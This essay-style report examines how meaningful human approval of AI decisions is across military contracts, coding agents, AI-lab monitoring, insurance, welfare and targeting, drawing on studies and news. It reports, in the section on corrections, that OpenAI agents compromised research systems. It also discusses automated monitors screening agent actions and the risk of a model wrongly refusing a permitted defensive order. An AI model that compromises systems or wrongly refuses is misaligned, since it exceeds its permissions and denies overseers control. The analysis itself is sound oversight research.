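How much OpenAI's ban restricts the Pentagon could depend on its exact wording. A contract that bars autonomous attacks in all circumstances would limit what commanders may do. One that bars them only "where law or Pentagon policy requires a human decision" would add almost nothing, because Directive 3000.09 already permits some weapons to attack without approval and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The two sides could also disagree about the word "direct". If a model chooses a target and a separate program fires the missile, a lawyer might argue that the model only gave advice.

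Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so any new agreement with Google, xAI or another supplier should include the "any lawful use" clause. The clause does not mention human control, but a supplier could in principle negotiate an extra promise alongside it, as OpenAI says it has.

Some of OpenAI's customers also cared about the terms. According to the Chicago Council, uninstalls of its platform rose by nearly 300%, a senior executive left and employees signed a protest letter. This is weak evidence of what large buyers want, because people who delete a chatbot from their phones are not choosing a tool for an organisation.

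### What a vendor's limit can protect

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have given individual officers very little control over decisions, because at best it guaranteed that a person would be present. The officer in the earlier example who approved 120 targets in 20 minutes would probably have satisfied it.

Anthropic also had little power to enforce the limits in its usage policy. On ordinary versions of Claude, it can combine a usage policy with training and with safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see and can't interrupt anything. The limits were purely contractual, so Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

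A vendor can train a model to refuse banned uses, which doesn't depend on anyone reporting a breach. But the model may be unable to verify that an officer has approved an attack, let alone studied the evidence. It may also refuse a permitted order. Suppose a ship uses an AI model to coordinate its defences, and the model misclassifies an order to intercept incoming missiles as a banned autonomous attack. The crew could die because of a restriction meant for something else. The majority took this danger seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

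Exceptions cause a different problem. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, an executive in San Francisco might have had to decide within minutes, without the evidence available to the commander. The person in the loop would then work for the vendor rather than the Pentagon. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy and this offer of exceptions.

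Vendor restrictions therefore do not clearly support the claim that organisations will demand tools that keep their employees in control. A restriction can stop leaders from removing people from decisions altogether, but it can also shift power from the buyer to the seller without giving employees any more control.

A more useful restriction might build the conditions for meaningful control into the product, including an approval step that the buyer can't turn off. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives American defence suppliers a reason to make that step optional. The National Law Review argues that the majority's reading is broad enough to cover standard commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who hasn't paid. A secretary of defense who considered a permanent approval step dangerous could presumably rely on the same reading. He would still have to determine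 in writing that exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available.

### Defending authority or keeping an option

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The Pentagon maintained this position throughout the dispute, yet it would not let Anthropic write that limit into its terms.

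The Pentagon may have been defending its own authority to decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but he objected to giving any vendor a veto. His public statement accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The demand also covered every restriction in every AI contract, as one would expect if the Pentagon objected to vendors setting limits in general. A government that needs a private company's permission to use a weapon has a problem even if the two agree today on how to use it, because the company could change its mind or interpret a vague term differently during a war.

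OpenAI's terms are the best evidence for this explanation, if they are what OpenAI claims. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI much the same limits that it refused from Anthropic. That would mean it was not determined to use AI for autonomous attacks, and that the dispute was about who interprets the limits, or about Anthropic's behaviour in public, as Lin believed.

The Pentagon may instead have wanted to keep the option of letting AI attack without human involvement. If it never intended to do so, it would have given up little by promising not to. Yet it chose to replace a system it had praised. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked effort to move all of the Pentagon's classified AI work to other models. The Pentagon also knew that "lawful" use includes some autonomous weapons, since its own directive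 permits them. In the targeting doctrine it approved two months after the break, it foresees "completely autonomous systems".

Anthropic couldn't block an operation that used a deployed copy of Claude Gov. It could at most complain, go to court, or train a more restrictive model next time, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. This also counts against the idea that the Pentagon feared only a veto. Its fear is easier to understand if it expected to want uses that the contract ruled out.

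Michael's later remarks seem to support this, but they are hard to rely on. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prevented the use of its AI for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", and that the Pentagon needed to do these things. But according to the court record, Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. RedState also lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic permitted.

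An organisation can value an option that it doesn't expect to use. Suppose the Pentagon sees a 2% chance that in the next few years it will need an AI model to attack without approval, and expects to lose $50bn if the model can't. If it couldn't replace the model in time, avoiding the restriction would be worth $1bn on average, five times the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. Parnell could then be telling the truth about what the Pentagon wanted in 2026, and the Pentagon would still have a strong reason to refuse the restriction.

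I think the evidence clearly shows that the Pentagon wanted freedom from vendor restrictions, but only suggests that it wanted freedom to remove people from decisions. It may have wanted both. A better test would be whether the Pentagon accepts the same limit from Congress, which has the authority to impose it. If the Pentagon supported a law requiring a person to approve every lethal attack, its dispute with Anthropic would look like a disagreement about who makes the rules. If it opposed the law, that would suggest it wanted to keep the option of attacking without a person's approval.

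### One buyer under one administration

Even if the Pentagon's demands were clear, they would be weak evidence of what most other buyers want. The same administration signed the July 2025 agreement while Anthropic's limits were in force, then changed its position within months, though what the military needed from AI had not obviously changed. Different leaders might change it again. Several former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that people who have run the armed forces disagree about the case, though they could have opposed the designation without wanting the limit on weapons.

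Other agencies' decisions add almost no independent evidence. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days because the president ordered it. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic, and according to Lin's order, they feared the repercussions of associating with the company. Nothing in the order suggests that they wanted to automate more decisions.

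A bank or hospital that dislikes a vendor's terms can negotiate or buy something else, but the Pentagon could also exclude the vendor from other companies' work or threaten to compel it to supply the product. Few other customers face an enemy that might attack while they wait for approval, and few write most of their own rules on human control, as the Pentagon does for autonomous weapons.

Finally, Anthropic combined its limit on autonomous weapons with a limit on mass surveillance. The surveillance limit concerned what the government may do to citizens, whether a person or a machine makes each decision. The Pentagon rejected both limits together, so its response doesn't show whether it would have accepted the limit on autonomous weapons alone.

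## What happens to human approval once tools are in use

Programmers who work with AI agents have left the most detailed records of what people do when they can refuse a machine's request. Lee's experience with Claude Code matches what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests for permission. Users can avoid the requests by confining the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, which takes effort to set up, or they can turn the requests off with a setting that has the word "dangerously" in its name.

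Many users turn off requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start without any requests for permission, and users approve 97% of the requests they do get. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

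More experienced users also give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the difference doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits.

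Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so the low rate doesn't show that users are careless about them. Plans are also easier to understand because they describe in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, while Lee found that commands can be hard to follow even for the people who use them. Users also see a plan at a point when it is easy to change course.

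Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out, such as which files to change. The agent took about ten actions per instruction, and more when the user knew the subject better, so delegating more work didn't necessarily mean understanding it less. An AI model classified the decisions from transcripts, and the study left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, where people presumably decide less.

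In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making human approval of each action the default for individuals and small teams. A second AI system now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic supports the change partly with records of real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the automated check. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic sells the product, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

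Some of the companies buying the tool wanted the change. Garner Health set the automated check as the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because tired engineers were bypassing the permission requests altogether. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work without step-by-step approval and engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic picked these customers to advertise its product, but their reasons for not wanting employees to approve every action are believable.

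### Reviewing the finished work

Lee expects human review of finished code to grow. He argues in Understanding AI that as agents take over routine coding, programmers can spend more time checking the code, which could make companies more careful about what they release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, just over double the 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% of the changes were labelled as written by AI.

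The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table converts these shares into numbers, starting from 100 changes in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 310 |
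| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Lee was therefore half right. People at this company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, but reviewers with twice the load probably looked less closely at each one.

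The company doesn't seem to have suffered from cutting back on checks. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though their measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much developers could spend on it. Its software helps businesses support their customers, so most mistakes probably did little harm. If so, cutting back fits the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile, because the dropped checks took more effort than they were worth. We can't infer much from this about what the company would do if a mistake could kill someone.

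### Inside the AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI are also among the heaviest users of agents. Some of their engineering decisions are high-impact, because a fault in a training or monitoring system could affect models that millions of people use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. People still supply the goal but no longer need to specify how to reach it. An automated reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are added. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

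Anthropic also rates how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". By the company's ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

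About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards, flagging about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passing about 50 of the most serious to people. Employees also see the results of the agents they direct, so human involvement goes beyond these 50 cases, but it does not amount to approval of individual actions.

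Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work driven by models, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher said that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half generations of models earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes steps of adoption in which people first manage agents by exception and later let AI start most of them. He placed Anthropic at the first step and "pushing toward" the second. Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal, and two researchers are too few to represent thousands. But the remarks are consistent with Bodkin and colleagues' own analysis of leading open-source AI projects. Output grew while human review comments per line of code fell, and the rate was far lower for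 accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understands an important part, work on it would stop until somebody does. This would test whether the staff have the information and competence for meaningful control. They know of no published scheme that makes such understanding a condition for continuing to develop advanced AI. The laboratories could adopt one without needing anything from a supplier, but apparently they haven't so far.

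People in the laboratories still choose the aims, at least according to their employers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, but this is weak evidence of who does the planning, because a two-line recommendation can determine what a team does for a month. The agents also still need help, as over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

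That need may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had pursued a direction that turned out badly, and asked its models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model from November 2025, and in 64% for its best model from April 2026. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But if the trend continues, researchers will have less reason to overrule the model, even on the questions they now reserve for themselves.

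### Insurance and welfare claims

A programmer who stops reading an agent's commands usually has to deal with the results, but the person who approves an insurance or welfare decision rarely suffers from it.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica relied on internal company documents and former employees. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that the company would pay for, which is much simpler than modern AI. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and that nobody went without care because of it, since it applied only after treatment.

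The time is the most damaging part of this report. If it is accurate, the doctors couldn't have opened a patient's file, so their control was nominal despite their legal authority and medical training. The refusals may still have been mostly correct, because a simple rule can correctly reject a claim that the policy doesn't cover. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna go ahead, without deciding whether its allegations were true.

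The evidence about UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is more disputed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. A target like that would leave an employee with almost no useful authority, whatever the written procedure was. UnitedHealth says the tool helps people plan care and doesn't decide what the company will pay for.

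Patients' families allege in a lawsuit that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten appealed refusals were overturned. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Those 18 patients were badly treated, but they probably had the strongest cases, so we can't infer from their success the error rate for the 9,980 who didn't appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed much of the lawsuit but allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed.

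American health insurance rules have moved towards requiring a human decision. Since 2024, private insurers in Medicare, the federal programme for older people, have had to consider each patient's circumstances and may not rely on an algorithm alone. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Neither rule sets a minimum time to spend on each decision.

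The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a review process that looks careful can fail when the reviewers lack information. The tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of fraud or error, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh laws also contributed, because they let officials reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

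### Targets in war

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures are right, Lavender marked thousands of people by mistake.

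Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and pointed to its rule on independent checks by analysts. The army confirms the system exists, so the dispute is about how officers used it. Records of when each officer opened a file and how many names they removed could settle this, but neither side has published any.

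There is less American evidence on how long approval takes. Maven, the US military's main targeting system, combines satellite images and other intelligence and uses AI to pick out possible targets. In 2024 a targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the time may be saved because he no longer has to search several programs for the same evidence, in which case he could know as much about each target as before. We can't tell from one officer's estimate how much of the time saved would otherwise have been spent judging the target.

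In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used both Maven and language models. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said a new network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. He gave no figure for how long officers had for each decision or how often they rejected a suggestion.

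During the war, a strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in Minab. The New York Times reported in March that the preliminary findings of a Pentagon investigation pointed to outdated intelligence, which still treated the school as part of the base. Bloomberg's account in June included no finding that AI had selected the building or failed to flag it.

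This evidence does not show that Minab was an AI failure. People using old maps hit the wrong buildings long before AI. If the reported cause is right, an officer who spent an hour checking the target against the same old records might have approved it too. The strike does show how much a reviewer depends on independent evidence, such as a recent photograph. It would become evidence about AI if investigators found that software had put the building on a target list, or that officers had skipped a check because the software let them work faster.

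### Why the public record is lopsided

Almost everything known about human approval in insurance, welfare and war comes from cases that went wrong, or that somebody believed had gone wrong. Newspapers don't report that a claims doctor read a file, disagreed with the software and approved payment for the operation. Suppose 100 insurers use similar software and 95 give their doctors enough time to review claims. If journalists expose three of the other five, every published case will be a scandal, even though most insurers behave well.

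Many failures also stay hidden. Robodebt was easier to detect because the Australian government sent notices to hundreds of thousands of people, who could compare them with their own payslips. But a patient who accepts a refusal may never learn that a doctor spent only a second on it, and the people who could testify about a mistaken air strike may be dead.

The software figures are biased in the opposite direction. Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to publish about their own products, and a company confident enough to let He and colleagues study its records is probably better run than most. These sources can show how human approval weakens, but not how often.

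### Who kept the choice of aims

| Decision | Who approved it | Time for each | How often they refused | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's command | The programmer | Not published | 3% | Vendor's own figures |
| A coding agent's plan | The programmer | Not published | 39% | Vendor's own figures |
| A code change at the software company | A colleague, for 68% of changes | Not published | Not published | Independent study of company records |
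| Refusal of a Cigna claim | A company doctor | 1.2 seconds | Not published | Internal documents seen by journalists; Cigna disputes the account |
| A name on Lavender's list | An intelligence officer | About 20 seconds | Not published | Anonymous officers; the army disputes the account |
| A target in Maven | A targeting officer | About 45 seconds | Not published | One officer's estimate from before the Iran war |

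The table has no refusal rate for any decision that could cost a patient money or lead to someone's death. Insurers and armed forces could easily count refusals, since their software presumably records them. They may have good reasons for secrecy, especially in war, but no other number would be better evidence that their reviewers matter.

At the strategic level, people chose the aims in all of these cases. Ministers decided to recover welfare payments, insurers' managers decided which costs to cut, and governments decided to go to war. At the operational level, human control varies. Programmers often send plans back, but Maven's ranking already influences what officers consider first. At the tactical level, approval became quick, silent or automatic in nearly every record, including in low-stakes software and, reportedly, in decisions to kill.

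This matches Lee's forecast that people will keep the larger choices. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who still set the aims are often not the ones who lose control of individual decisions. A programmer who lets an agent run freely gives up a small choice but still judges the result and can usually undo it. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds for each claim has very little control over a decision issued under the doctor's name, and doesn't get to review it again. The manager who designed the process never sees the patient but has plenty of control over the organisation.

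### After something goes wrong

Organisations sometimes restore checks. Before Australia introduced the automated Robodebt scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 possible overpayments a year. The scheme raised that to as many as 20,000 a week, using a person's average income over a year to estimate what they had earned in each fortnight. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from these estimates alone and required further evidence of the person's earnings. It later promised to refund A$721m.

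This restored more than a formal sign-off, because an official now had to have evidence that could prove the notice wrong. But the change took more than three years, although the people who received the notices had complained from the start. They couldn't go elsewhere. The law finally made the government, as the buyer, change course while it was facing a case in the Federal Court, where it conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

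OpenAI acted much faster in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that runs them during training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's managers evidently could stop their agents' work, which is the kind of control that matters most at the strategic level. Afterwards, the company mostly added stronger barriers and wider monitoring, and it doesn't mention any new requirement for employees to approve agents' actions.

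Further limits that OpenAI imposed on its most capable model, Astra, on August 7 also led its researchers to switch to models the limits didn't cover. In the following week, the computing power given to research with Astra-class models fell by 59%, and greater use of other models made up for about 85% of that fall.

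## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI

Workplace records rarely show whether a reviewer improved a decision, because nobody wrote down what the right decision was. In an experiment, the researchers usually know the right answer, so they can compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people deciding with the AI's help.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed every difference in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and labelling pictures. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

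The gain over unaided doctors is encouraging for a hospital whose doctors work without AI, but it can't show whether doctors working with AI do better than the AI alone. A hospital that could let the AI decide needs to know that.

### Who knows more, the reviewer or the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI was better, people working with it scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks.

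| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

On the bird pictures, the AI alone got 27 in 100 wrong and people using it got only 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone again got 27 wrong, but people using it got 31 wrong because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to trust it.

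This pattern fits the earlier factory example, in which review was no longer worthwhile once the tool improved, even though the reviewers were just as careful. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing. A person made the final choice in more than 95% of the arrangements, as in most human approval schemes.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest don't show what an organisation would gain or lose by dropping its reviewers. AI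 agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Doctors and language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model could have got better answers from it than they produced themselves, but they apparently made little use of them.

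In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) thought doctors might need a better way of working with the model. They gave 70 American doctors the same written cases and a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed.

| Arrangement | Average score | Doctor's time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | Not reported |
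| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Doctor uses the AI from the start | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | None |

The doctors clearly did better with AI than without it, but the differences among the other three rows could be due to chance. The score for the AI alone comes from only 30 answers, and the paper's abstract reports it as 90%.

A hospital that paid for 10 to 12 minutes of a doctor's time on each of these cases would have got no measurable improvement on the AI's answer. It would still need doctors, because the cases relied on somebody having already examined the patients and ordered the tests. The scoring also rewarded good reasoning across the whole case, so it might not reveal the value of a reviewer who rarely adds anything but occasionally prevents a death. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized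 controlled trial* reports a similar result for treatment decisions, where doctors made better choices with AI but did no better than the AI alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a larger gain in a more realistic simulation, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. When an AI assistant suggested diagnoses during the consultation, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of cases, compared with 62% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Doctors working without the assistant couldn't consult anything else, which favoured the AI, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

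### When the advice is wrong

Average scores can hide what happens when the AI makes a mistake, which is when an organisation most needs its reviewers. According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

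Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. If reviewers corrected serious errors at the same rates in practice, q, the chance that a reviewer corrects such an error, would be between about 0.2 and 0.5, depending on experience. An organisation that hired very experienced reviewers instead of inexperienced ones would then catch more than twice as many errors but still miss over half.

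*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI. In the Spanish simulation, doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion 56% of the time when they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time when it was hidden. Some diagnoses matched even when the suggestion was hidden because doctors and AI make some of the same mistakes. The 17-point difference could be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

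Errors that people and AI share are a serious problem for human review, because reviewers are least likely to catch mistakes they would have made themselves. They are most likely to catch mistakes that look odd.

### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a military task. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then showed a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, said it came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and let people change their answer.

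People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after getting its advice. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, so people who changed their answers less often didn't necessarily make better decisions.

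*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier experiment. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

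The two groups were equally likely to reject correct advice. The researchers counted this in about 45% of the easier rounds, but acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers. Rejecting correct information can also kill people, as it did in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

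The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, perhaps because West Point teaches them about AI. But people were not randomly assigned to that training. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later.

### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of reviewer that the AI Act relies on. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some chose without AI, some saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw recommendations from a system that favoured men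 and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and biased systems equally often. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair system treated men and women about equally, and those with the biased system favoured men. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice.

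A biased recommendation can therefore distort the overall result even if reviewers reject it almost half the time, so frequent overrides in an organisation's records are no better proof of meaningful control than rare ones. These reviewers had the authority to choose, an explanation of each recommendation and a warning about the bias, but they still didn't remove the bias from the result.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. This trust adds little protection, since it is strongest where the official would have made the same decision anyway.

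### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, anticipated much of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He points out that many laws let governments use algorithms if a person oversees the final decision. If people can't do this job, the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it without fixing it. The American advice on AI in federal hiring, described earlier, carries this risk.

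Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the AI Act that organisations should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

Defenders of oversight rules can argue that the rules serve purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can respond to them, and a court may need a person to hold responsible. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In those cases, the useful comparison is between people with and without AI, and people usually do better with it.

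This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who approves refusals without reading them, because that reviewer neither corrects mistakes nor listens to the claimant. A harder problem for Green is that some decisions are too rare to test. A government can measure how well caseworkers review 30,000 benefit claims, but it can't run a realistic trial of how a president would review advice about a nuclear attack. If it required proof that human review works in such cases, it would have to give up either the AI or the human reviewer, and most people would presumably prefer to give up the AI.

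### Changes to the way people review

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to protect their independence, but it didn't improve the results in Everett and colleagues' trial. Doctors who answered first scored about the same overall as those who used the AI from the start, and 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, and the AI was better than the unaided doctors, so the trial mostly measured how quickly doctors adopted good answers. Deciding first is more likely to help when the AI is wrong.

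In the same trial, the researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it was copying from the doctor. If a tool's "second opinion" partly repeats the reviewer's own, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right. The tool therefore has to produce its own answer before it sees the reviewer's.

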